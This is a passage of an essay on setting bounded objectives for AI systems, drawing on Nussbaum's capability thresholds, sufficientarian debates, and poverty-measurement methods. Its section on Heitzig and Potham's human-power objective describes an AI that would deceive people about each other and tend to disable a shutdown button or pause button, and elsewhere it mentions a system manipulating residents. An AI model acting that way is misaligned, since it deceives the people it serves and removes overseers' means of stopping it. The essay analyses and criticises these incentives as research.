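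Nussbaum's list gives some protection because it includes practical reason. She says that people who are well fed but have no power to plan their own nutrition are being cared for like infants. A system that manipulated residents into accepting less would undermine their practical reason, so it would fail the target even if every other measure looked good. To detect this, the town would need a measure of practical reason that the system had no part in designing.

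## What an AI should do once the thresholds are met

Suppose an AI system has brought every resident of a town over all ten thresholds and its measurements are accurate. It still has to keep the clinics and schools running, but part of its budget is left over. Nussbaum gives no general rule for spending the rest, and philosophers disagree about whether justice bears on the choice.

### Enough, and nothing more

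In 1987, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made the best-known case for having enough as an ideal. In his view, a person has enough money if they are content with what they have, or could reasonably be content with it, even if more might be useful to them. *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism* (Shields, 2012) quotes his explanation that "enough" means meeting a standard rather than reaching a limit. Once everyone meets the standard, he thinks it is "of no moral consequence whether some had more than others".

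In 2007, Paula Casal divided this doctrine into two theses. The positive thesis is that it is especially important for people to live above some threshold. The negative thesis is that no further distributive rules apply above it. Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, points out that the negative thesis can mean either that people below the threshold always come first, or that justice sets no rules for sharing benefits among people who already have enough. The first meaning is why Widerquist's speed limit keeps falling. Only the second applies in a town where nobody is below a threshold.

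Casal objects to the negative thesis with the example of a hospital that already gives every patient enough medicine, food and comfort. It then receives a donation of visitors' rooms, delicious meals and excellent films, and the administrators arbitrarily give all of it to a few patients. This seems unfair even though nobody lacks anything they need. Shields, quoted in Vandamme's *Why not More Equality?* (2017), similarly complains that someone who accepts the negative thesis cannot condemn a tax that takes more from the worse off than from the rich, as long as everyone stays above the threshold.

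An AI system that aimed only to meet thresholds would be worse than Casal's administrators. It would have no reason to share the meals fairly, or even to give them to three patients rather than let them rot, so it would pass up benefits that required no sacrifice.

Some philosophers defend indifference to inequality above the threshold. Roger Crisp suspects that opposition to this view comes from envy, and thinks justice should rest on compassion, which we do not feel for well-off people who have less than other well-off people. Vandamme answers that a judgment can be correct even if it comes from envy. He adds that comfortable people, including most professional philosophers, should distrust a principle that suits them so well. Crisp's argument also does not address waste, since people can object to meals going uneaten without envying anyone.

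### Rules for what lies above the thresholds

Shields keeps the positive thesis but replaces the negative one with the shift thesis, which holds that once people have enough, the weight of our reasons to benefit them further changes at a different rate. For example, the reason to raise someone's health by one unit might weigh 10 at every level up to 5, then 9 at level 6, 8 at level 7, and so on. The shift occurs at level 5. If we simply gave people more priority the worse off they were, the weight would fall smoothly as their health improved, with no shift at any level.

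Our reasons for caring about a good can also be different above the threshold. Timmer suggests that below a threshold for education, we might care about schooling because it is good for children. Above it, we might care about equality, because parents who spend far more on schooling than others can undermine equal opportunity.

Vandamme stresses that the shift thesis needs a second principle for people who have enough. Shields allows many candidate principles, including equality and the greatest total benefit, and doesn't choose between them. Vandamme calls this agnosticism, to distinguish it from Frankfurt's indifference. Nussbaum is similarly agnostic. A philosopher can reasonably leave the question open, but an AI with no instruction about the surplus will act as it would if its designers were indifferent.

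Nussbaum doesn't say how to distribute the surplus once everyone meets the thresholds, but her view permits less inequality than this suggests, because people have enough political liberty only if they have as much as everyone else. If the system gave the surplus to a few families and they used it to buy influence over elections, everyone else would fall below that threshold. This would rule out some vast fortunes, but it doesn't affect Casal's example of the films.

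Another approach is to add thresholds. Hickey (2023), in *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views*, describes a proposal by Robert Huseby in which the requirements of justice end only at a second, much higher level of well-being. A system would keep working until everyone reached that level. By that point, inequality and waste would matter less, but the system would have to push its measures much further, with more risk that they would stop tracking people's lives.

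Hickey argues for an upper limit on what anyone may own, a view Ingrid Robeyns named limitarianism in 2017. He thinks the difference between incomes of $60,000 and $65,000 may not matter, but the difference between $15,000 and $1,000,000 does, even if $15,000 is just enough. He also argues that a minimum for everyone already implies some limit. If ten people share 30 units and each is entitled to 2, nobody can justly hold more than 12, their own 2 plus the surplus of 10.

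That implied limit is weak, since it lets one person take the whole surplus. Robeyns's version is stronger, but she designed it for a world where many people lack enough, so it might no longer apply once everyone is above the thresholds. An upper limit also rules out only some recipients. If everyone is below the limit, the designer still has to decide what to do with the surplus.

| View | Instruction for the surplus | What happens to Casal's donation |
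|---|---|---|
| Negative thesis | Stop | Sharing, favouritism and waste are equally acceptable |
| Shift thesis | Follow a second principle, which the designer must choose | It depends on the principle |
| Nussbaum's thresholds | Keep political rights equal and leave the rest to people | Patients or the public decide |
| A second, higher threshold | Continue to the higher level, then stop | Patients below the higher level benefit |
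| Upper limit | Give nothing more to anyone at the limit | A few patients can receive it all only if they stay within the limit |

### Stop, defer or maximize

Telling the system to stop best fits the idea of a bounded target. The system then maintains the thresholds and leaves everything else alone. This need not waste much money, because the system can return what it doesn't spend to the town. But the town also loses whatever else the system could have done, which might have included finding a cure for hay fever in an afternoon.

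A designer could instead have the system defer to people's own plans. London and Heidari's model already protects each person's best available lives from interference, and a deferential system would also help people pursue them. But plans can conflict. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to coordinate their work. The paper counts this as disempowerment if the assistant leaves a bystander less able to reach their goals than a reference assistant would have. The floor rule might not prevent this, because all the team members could still be above every threshold.

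Deference can also turn into preference maximization. If developers train the system to satisfy as many requests as possible, it again has an incentive to steer people towards easy ones. A bounded system might give each resident an equal share of the surplus money and computing time, carry out each person's requests within that share, and then stop. This would prevent the favouritism in Casal's hospital without requiring anyone to define a good life.

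The remaining option is to choose a further quantity *V*, such as economic output or average happiness, and have the system solve this problem:

maximize *V* subject to every person being at or above every threshold

This is an unbounded objective inside a constraint, as with Ratti and Graves's diabetes meals. As long as the best plan for *V* leaves everyone above the thresholds, the system behaves as if the thresholds did not exist. If *V* competes with people's health, the system can push everyone down to the threshold, as in the town health budget example, so it can take more from people who are better off.

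Goodhart's law applies both to *V* and to the measures behind the thresholds. Once the constraint restricts *V*, the system gains from any plan that lowers people's real health without lowering their measured health.

The shift thesis can produce a milder version if the weights eventually reach zero. In the earlier example, they reach zero at level 15, so benefits above the threshold are worth at most 55 per person (10 + 9 + … + 1). The objective then has an upper bound, but the system would still maximize until it reached that bound, and it could still use resources without limit to become more certain that it had reached it.

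### Supporting people's flourishing

*Positive Alignment*, by researchers from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, argues that preventing harm gives AI developers a "floor without ceiling". It describes an AI system's possible behaviour as a landscape. Some valleys are failures, such as flattery or manipulation, and safety training keeps the system out of them. This leaves a wide region, which the paper calls "satisficing", where the system is not unsafe but does not reliably help anyone live well. The paper proposes training that draws the system into other valleys, where its behaviour is stable and good for people. It compares this to a doctor who promotes health as well as treating disease.

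The proposals cover every stage of development. Developers would add examples of wise and considerate conversation to the training data, whereas today they mostly filter out bad material. Systems would remember a user's long-term goals and sometimes resist impulses that conflict with them. Researchers would follow users over time to see whether an assistant helped them grow or made them dependent. One suggested measure counts a task as a success only if the user also gains skills that help them do it alone, which is close to measuring a capability.

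To avoid paternalism, the paper says users and communities should decide what a system aims at, and some may prefer one that simply follows instructions. It also warns that optimizing a single proxy for well-being, such as happiness or productivity, could distort the life it is meant to improve, because a good life may include struggle and moral conflict.

Its criticism of floors applies less to Nussbaum's thresholds than to ordinary safety rules, because a system can avoid harm by refusing to answer but cannot meet a threshold for education that way. The proposal is also unclear about whether flourishing has a stopping point. The valley metaphor suggests one, but the abstract refers to "maximizing human flourishing", and the paper defines no level that would be enough. Until long-term results are available, it recommends short-term measures such as a user's sense of autonomy and competence.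 A strong optimizer could raise those scores by making people feel capable when they are not.

The paper also expresses the hope that positive aims will prevent problems such as flattery. It supports this with an analogy to positive psychology, which has reduced some psychiatric symptoms. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but it needs to be tested in an experiment with AI systems.

### An objective based on human power

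Jobst Heitzig, who supervised the work on aspiration-based agents, has also helped design an objective for a system that does maximize, up to a point. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes that an AI should increase people's power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) revises this objective, deriving much of its formula from axioms and citing Sen as an inspiration.

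The system never tries to guess what anyone actually wants. It needs a model of the world and of how people would behave if they had each possible goal, including the mistakes they would make. The revised version then works in five steps:

1. For each person and each possible goal, estimate *C*, the probability that the person would achieve it, with a discount for delay.
2. Combine the goals into the person's power, *I* = log₂(sum of *C*²), measured in bits. The exponent can be any number above 1, but Heitzig and Potham suggest 2.
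3. Combine the people into a total, *P* = −log₂(sum of 2^(−*ξI*)). A larger *ξ* gives more protection to those with the least power.
4. Combine present and future values of *P* into a long-term score, with penalties for risk and for large differences over time.
5. Choose an action at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely.

If Ana can bring about any one of four outcomes for certain, her power is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If each attempt would succeed only half the time, the sum is 4 × (½)² = 1 and her power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The formula therefore gives more weight to options people can count on, much as Nussbaum's requirement of security does.

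An extra option raises the total by more when it goes to someone with few options. Suppose *ξ* is 1, Ana has four certain options and Ben has two. Giving Ben two more raises *P* by more than giving Ana any number of extra options. Two of the axioms limit how much Ana's extra options can add. One requires that adding an all-powerful person leaves the total unchanged. The other requires that some of one person's losses are too large to be offset by any gain to an equally powerful person. But the axioms allow any *ξ* above zero, and if the designer sets it below 1, a large enough gain for Ana raises *P* by more than Ben's two extra options.

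The objective avoids the worst of the indifference problem, because benefits to people who already have a lot still count a little. Widerquist thought any workable theory needed this. But no level of power counts as enough, so the target is unbounded.

It also permits trades that Nussbaum forbids. Heitzig and Potham prove that if everyone involved has 1 bit of power, no gain to 2^*ξ* − 1 other people can make up for taking away one person's last choice between two options. With *ξ* = 1, the value they used in 2025, a gain to one other person cannot outweigh Ben's loss of that choice, but gains to two people can. If Ana and a neighbour each go from two options to five, *P* rises even though Ben no longer has any choice. Protecting him against gains to the other 999 residents of the town would require a *ξ* of about 10.

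Another problem is that the formula counts goals without weighting them by importance. A resident who can paint their house any of 1,024 colours but may not vote could score 10 bits, while one who may vote but has only two colours to choose from could score 2. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that goals with many variations can distort the measure. They suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal, but the result then depends on how finely the model divides the world into states. They prefer to avoid a list of central capabilities because compiling one is difficult, but the purpose of Nussbaum's list is to distinguish capabilities like voting from choices like paint colour.

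### What the system learned, and what it might do

Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small grid world with one simulated human. A locked door that the human could not open blocked access to part of the grid. The system had no information about where the human wanted to go, so it treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

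This experiment shows that the objective can produce useful help even when a person's goal is unknown. But it included only one human, so it could not test the fairness formula. A mistake in the measure also could not have harmed that person. The 2026 paper adds no experiment and leaves testing to a companion paper.

Heitzig and Potham make the system maximize only softly because they expect their measure to miss some aspects of power, and full maximization might drive those aspects to a terrible level. In the revised version, an action that scores one bit higher is 2^*β* times as likely. With *β* = 5, the final value in the grid-world experiment, that is 32 times. If the measure overrates a harmful action by three bits, the action becomes about 33,000 times as likely relative to the alternatives. Soft maximization therefore helps with small errors but offers little protection from large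 ones. A quantilizer is safer in this respect because it limits how far an action's probability can rise above its probability in the trusted set. Randomness also means that the system will occasionally choose an action that it rates as disastrous.

Heitzig and Potham are frank about the other incentives their objective creates. One is to deceive people about each other. In their example, two people can each cooperate or defect:

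| Choices | Chance that each person achieves their goal |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3/4 each |
| One defects, one cooperates | 1 for the defector, 1/3 for the cooperator |
| Both defect | 1/6 each |

Someone who expects the other person to defect does best by cooperating, so the system can get both to cooperate by deceiving each into believing that the other will defect. The worse-off person's chance rises from 1/3 to 3/4, but neither person is making an informed decision. This would damage practical reason, one of the capabilities on Nussbaum's list.

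The system might also gain more power than the people it helps. If it does research and shares the results, it may be the only one able to understand and use some of them. It would tend to disable any button for destroying it, because people would permanently lose its help if it were destroyed. It would usually, but not always, leave a pause button working. In one calculation in the 2026 paper, the human has 90 units of power without the system and 100 with it. The system keeps the pause button enabled only if the chance of the human pressing it at any given step is below about one in eleven.

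Heitzig and Potham think it is unclear whether these effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase measured human power. That reply is weak for the buttons. People most urgently need a way to stop the system when its measure of human power is wrong, and a wrong measure cannot justify taking away their means of stopping it.

### Power as a limit on the system

Heitzig and Potham also suggest using their measure as a constraint, which looks more promising here. The system could take an action only if the expected long-term score was at least what it would be if today's total power continued unchanged. Within that limit, it would help its current user. They warn that sometimes no action may satisfy such a constraint.

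This constraint would fit well with a system that meets the ten thresholds and then defers to people's plans. The thresholds would guarantee everyone a minimum, and the constraint would protect some of what people have above it. The constraint could not replace the thresholds, because it starts from today's distribution, however badly off some people are.

The constraint applies to a total, so large gains for Ana and her neighbour could still offset Ben's loss. A designer could check for losses to each person separately, using the comparison with a reference assistant from *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. But reserving a meeting room for one person nearly always takes an option away from someone else, so the designer would have to allow small losses and set a limit on them.

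## When capabilities or people compete for the same resources

In most places shortages will come long before surpluses. Nussbaum gives the example of poor parents in Gujarat who feel they have to keep a child out of school because the family can't survive without the child's wages. The child then misses the education that justice requires, but sending her to school may leave the family hungry.

Nussbaum thinks schooling and food are both entitlements, so choosing either over the other wrongs someone. Asking only how to trade one against the other, as an economist naturally would, leaves this out. A standard cost-benefit analysis would record the lost schooling as a large cost that the food outweighs. She calls the choice tragic because lost schooling is a different kind of loss, one that nobody would have to bear in a fully just society.

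A government that recognizes a tragic choice still owes the child an education even after it finds the best trade-off, and it has to ask how to prevent such choices. Kerala's flexible school hours and free midday meal removed the conflict, because the meal was worth more to families than the wages their children lost. According to Nussbaum, the programme almost wiped out illiteracy in the state, and India's Supreme Court then required all government schools to provide the meal.

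In London and Heidari's terms, the family had no available life that met every threshold, and Kerala created one. An AI system that only picks the best option on a fixed list would never find this kind of solution. Its designers could have it record the claims it fails to meet and search for changes that would let it meet them. Nussbaum expects that a solution usually exists if the thresholds are reasonable, but finding one may take years while the child is growing up.

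### Whether the options can be ranked

Sen thinks tragic choices reveal a fault in standard economics, which requires a complete ranking of outcomes. In his view, nobody can rank one tragic option above the other. Nussbaum agrees that a complete ranking is too much to ask, but she thinks some tragic options can be ranked. In Aeschylus' play *Seven against Thebes*, for example, Eteocles must either kill his brother or let the city be destroyed. Killing his brother is a horrible wrong, but the destruction of the city is clearly worse.

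Her view is easier to build into a machine, because a system can take the better option and still treat the other claim as unmet. On Sen's view, a system facing a tragic choice has no best option, so the designer has to specify what it should do.

Such cases would be common if the designer refused to weigh capabilities against each other, because one option would beat another only if it were at least as good on all ten. Suppose two options differ on all ten, and each is equally likely to be ahead on any one, independently of the others. One of the two would be ahead on all ten in only 1 case out of 512. Rough agreement about weights, of the kind Sen recommends, would settle more cases but not all.

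### What to secure first

Wolff and De-Shalit suggest two ideas for choosing where to start. A fertile functioning tends to improve a person's other capabilities. A corrosive disadvantage is a deprivation that does particularly wide damage to the rest of a person's life. For Vasanti, the loan from the women's organization was fertile because it meant she did not have to return to her abusive husband, and it helped her to work, take part in politics and make friends. The violence had been corrosive because it threatened her health, emotions and relationships as well as her safety.

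The most fertile item may be credit in one town and education or land ownership in another. Nussbaum thinks the best way to prevent future tragic choices is often to spend scarce resources on an especially fertile item. All ten capabilities remain goals, so this is a rule about timing and doesn't make one capability a substitute for another.

She complains that Wolff and De-Shalit don't say clearly whether the good effects come from the functioning or the capability. The answer would affect what an AI system should do. If people benefit from the chance to make friends, the system can provide places to meet. If they benefit only from having friends, it has a reason to push them into company they may not want.

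The system also has to estimate fertility, and that estimate is another proxy. Suppose a budget can pay for loans to 100 women or eye surgery for 150 people. If each loan ends one shortfall now and two more within three years, the loans end 300 shortfalls and the surgery ends 150. But the two later gains are only forecast, and choosing the loans leaves 150 people with poor eyesight. A system that compares thousands of projects will tend to pick those whose forecasts are too optimistic.

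The idea becomes more dangerous if a system uses it to choose between people. Treating a teacher before a retired neighbour might do more for other residents, but Nussbaum rejects using some people as a means to other people's capabilities. A designer could respect this by counting only later benefits to the person helped, though that would ignore how a loan to a mother helps her children.

### Rules for choosing now

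None of this helps a system that must act today when no option meets every threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5 for health and 5 for education, and the system must choose among three plans for a girl in one of these families.

| Plan | Health | Education | Total shortfall | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

A strict order of priority with health first leads to plan A. Under this order, the system never gives up health for education, but it may give up any amount of education for the slightest gain in health. If a designer ranked all ten capabilities this way, only the first would be fully protected. Nussbaum doesn't rank them. She says that practical reason and affiliation organize the other eight, by which she means that good policy on health or work should respect people's choices and relationships. She doesn't say that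 these two come first. Widerquist's argument would also apply to a strict order that starts with health, because there is always more to spend on health.

Minimizing the total shortfall leads to plan C if the two capabilities have equal weight. If a unit of health counts for more than 1⅓ units of education, the choice switches to plan A. No weights lead to plan B, even though only that plan keeps both gaps below 3. As in Ben's case, the rule allows trade-offs below the thresholds, which Nussbaum forbids. But the public can see and argue about the weights, which set how much of one capability makes up for a loss in the other.

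Protecting the worst off means choosing plan B, because its largest gap is smaller than any other plan's. This rule needs no exchange rate between capabilities, but it still requires comparing a gap in health with a gap in education, so it does not treat them as different in kind. Smaller gaps also don't count until one of them becomes the largest. Applied to a whole town, the rule could require spending the entire budget on a tiny improvement for one resident with an incurable illness. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) suggests judging decision-making systems by the average position of the worst-off 5%, so that a single extreme case doesn't determine the result. Within that 5%, however, one person's gain can again make up for another's loss.

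The last possibility is to let people decide. The system would describe the three plans and state which claims each one leaves unmet. It would then need no exchange rate of its own, but someone would still be giving up health for education or the reverse. It also matters who decides, because the girl's parents have an interest in her wages, and people who have never had good schools may not expect them. Whoever writes the list of plans has influence too, since a list without school meals makes the conflict look unavoidable. If nobody answers, the girl's situation stays the same, so the system needs a default.

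A workable compromise might be for legislators to settle common conflicts in advance and for the system to refer unusual ones. Under any of these rules, the system can also preserve part of Nussbaum's idea by recording the shortfall as still owed. If it chooses plan A, it should keep the girl's four missing units of education on record, and no later improvement in her health should cancel them.

### A poverty measure with several thresholds

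Economists already have a practical way to combine thresholds. Alkire, Foster and colleagues, in *Multidimensional Poverty Measurement and Analysis*, describe a method that works in four steps:

1. Choose a set of indicators and a cutoff for each. A person below a cutoff is deprived in that indicator. As under the shortfall rule, anything above the cutoff makes no difference.
2. Give each indicator a weight, and add up the weights of each person's deprivations to get a deprivation score.
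3. Choose a second cutoff for the score. People at or above it count as poor.
4. Multiply *H*, the share of people who are poor, by *A*, the average score of those people. The result is *M*₀, the adjusted headcount ratio.

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and researchers at Oxford use this method for a global index with ten indicators. They are not Nussbaum's ten capabilities. They cover only health, education and living standards, and leave out such things as political freedom and friendship. On a scale of 18 points, each of the four health and education indicators is worth 3 points and each of the six living-standard indicators is worth 1. A household is poor if it has at least 6 points, a third of the total. UNDP's *Technical note. Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2025) works through an example with four households:

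| Household | People | Points out of 18 | Poor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | No |
| 2 | 7 | 13 | Yes |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | Yes |
| 4 | 4 | 9 | Yes |

*H* = 16/20 = 0.80

*A* = (7 × 13 + 5 × 7 + 4 × 9) / (16 × 18) = 0.5625

*M*₀ = 0.80 × 0.5625 = 0.45

If household 2 gets electricity, its score drops to 12 points and *M*₀ falls to 0.43, although the same number of people are poor. *M*₀ is a better target than a plain headcount because it reflects this progress.

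It still departs from Nussbaum's theory. The weights make deprivations interchangeable at fixed ratios, so ending undernourishment in a household counts exactly as much as providing electricity, clean water and a toilet. Alkire and colleagues accept that the weights and cutoffs are value judgements and leave them to the method's users. Household 1 has lost a child and cooks with a polluting fuel, but it contributes nothing to *M*₀ because it is below the second cutoff. The global index also treats each household as a unit, so a woman who never went to school doesn't count as deprived in years of schooling if her husband completed six years.

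The second cutoff would cause more problems for an optimizer than it does in a survey. Suppose a system can end two living-standard deprivations in either household 2 or household 3. Helping household 3 would reduce its points from 7 to 5. It would no longer count as poor, so none of its remaining points would count either, and *M*₀ would fall by 0.097. Helping household 2, which has more people and nearly twice as many points, would lower *M*₀ by only 0.039. The system would therefore choose household 3. If the second cutoff were 1 point, so that any deprivation counted, the system would choose household 2 instead. That cutoff would also bring household 1 back into the measure, which is closer to what Nussbaum wants.

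Alkire and colleagues offer two further measures that, unlike *M*₀, record how far someone is below a cutoff. If the cutoff is 5, a person at level 4 has a gap of one fifth and a person at level 1 has a gap of four fifths. *M*₁ uses these gaps, so the second person counts four times as much as the first. *M*₂ squares them, so the second person counts sixteen times as much. But both measures need data in which the distances between levels are meaningful, and such data are less common.

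A designer should track the number of poor people as well as the share. UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion of the 6.3 billion people in 108 countries are poor, and that the number has risen for the first time since the index began in 2010. In Angola and Zambia, the share of people who are poor fell but population growth raised the number, according to UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026). A system judged on *M*₀ could similarly appear to make progress while more people fell short.

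### Favouring the people nearest the line

When people compete for the same resources, the headcount rule favours those closest to the threshold, as Chicago's schools seem to have done. Knight (2021) calls this the inverted priority objection in *Enough is too much*. Timmer (2022) gives an example in *Weighted sufficientarianisms* with four people and a threshold of 10. The headcount rule ranks (10, 1, 1, 1) above (9, 9, 9, 9) because one person reaches the threshold in the first distribution and nobody does in the second.

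A headcount is still right for some goods, as it is for survival after a grave injury. Hertweck and colleagues describe a medicine that cures people who take a whole pill and does nothing for people who take half. They also describe ten people who each need five units of a resource to survive, with only forty units available. Equal shares of four units would save no one, while maximizing the headcount would save eight people. They conclude from the pill example that a fairness test for a threshold should ignore how far below it people fall. That conclusion doesn't extend to most capabilities. For example, a child who gets half the schooling she needs is much better off than one who gets none.

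They add that it may look good if 95% of people reach a threshold, but it is a serious injustice if the remaining 5% all belong to one social group.

Roger Crisp and Robert Huseby answer the headcount objection by giving priority to the worst off among people below the line. Knight accepts that this works, but a designer has to write this priority into the system because a bare sufficiency rule doesn't include it. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) discusses employment agencies that use predictions to allocate support programmes. Its sufficiency rule gives support to jobseekers whose resources are below a threshold. That rule doesn't determine who goes first if there are more such jobseekers than places, but the paper's priority rule does by ranking jobseekers by hardship.

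Timmer thinks the usual sufficientarian goal of providing "enough, or as close to enough as is possible" is ambiguous. It could mean getting as many people as possible over the line before helping the rest, which brings back the headcount problem. Or it could mean that the line matters only when everyone can reach it, in which case it would seldom matter. He prefers to weigh getting people over the line against reducing the total shortfall, which means someone must choose another weight. In his example, the total shortfall is 27 in the first distribution and 4 in the second, so the second is better unless getting one person over the line is worth more than 23 units of shortfall.

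### When reaching the threshold costs too much

Knight's main objection is to sufficientarians who give the threshold absolute priority. He sets the threshold at 100 and describes four cases in which he thinks this priority is excessive.

| What the priority ignores | The option Knight prefers | The option absolute priority requires |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the benefit | One person at 200, one at 99 | Both at 100 |
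| Number of people who benefit | Ten people at 200, one at 99 | All eleven at 100 |
| Responsibility | Hard workers at 200, people who chose not to work at 99 | Hard workers at 100, the others at 200 |
| Fairness above the threshold | 200, 200 and 99 | 300, 100 and 100 |

He argues that capability theories are especially vulnerable because they set a separate threshold for each capability. The smallest shortfall in any one capability would justify denying benefits of any size to people who already have enough. An AI system would apply such a rule far more consistently than a government does, since human officials would probably ignore a one-unit shortfall if ending it meant halving everyone else's prospects.

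Crisp replies that trivial benefits don't count, so moving someone from 99 to 100 may have no special priority. Knight answers that the problem remains, because at some point a tiny increase in the size of a benefit would turn it from trivial into one that outweighs everything above the threshold.

He suggests that sufficientarians should give benefits below the threshold extra weight instead of absolute priority. In the first case, ending the shortfall gains one unit below the threshold and costs 100 units above it. The system still chooses equality at 100 if a unit below the threshold counts 101 times as much as a unit above it, but leaves one person at 99 if it counts 99 times as much. Knight points out that this approach requires justifying a particular weight, which absolute priority avoids.

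Timmer proposes two thresholds, one for basic needs and one for a very good life. Benefits below the lower threshold get absolute priority over benefits above the higher one, and all other benefits are weighed against each other. Luxuries for the rich could then never outweigh a slight gain for someone in poverty, but large gains for people in the middle could. He accepts that one poor person's small gain could outweigh an extra year of good life for each of a billion very well-off people. He thinks such cases hardly ever arise, since hundreds of millions of people live in extreme poverty and few are that well off. This reply would be weaker if AI made most people rich, because fewer people would be below the lower threshold and more would be above the higher one.

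His proposal also seems to allow a cycle. Suppose plan L gives a modest benefit to one person in poverty, plan M gives large benefits to many people in the middle, and plan H gives enormous benefits to even more people at the top. With large enough numbers, M can outweigh L and H can outweigh M. But L has absolute priority over H. If a system had to choose among all three, each plan would be worse than one of the others. A designer could prevent this by capping the combined weight of all benefits at the top, so that even the smallest benefit that counts at the bottom outweighs them.

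Knight lists Nussbaum among those who give thresholds absolute priority, because Nussbaum makes reaching them a necessary condition of justice. This condition implies that a society is unjust while anyone is below a threshold, but it doesn't determine which of two unjust outcomes is better. Nussbaum's example of Eteocles also suggests that the better option can still wrong someone.

That allows a more moderate answer to one of Knight's examples. Replacing a shabby airport terminal would make life slightly more pleasant for ten million passengers a year, but a few construction workers would probably be seriously injured. Knight thinks the project is permissible. Someone who shares Nussbaum's view of tragic choices could agree and still insist that the airport owes the injured workers care and an income and should look for a safer way to build.
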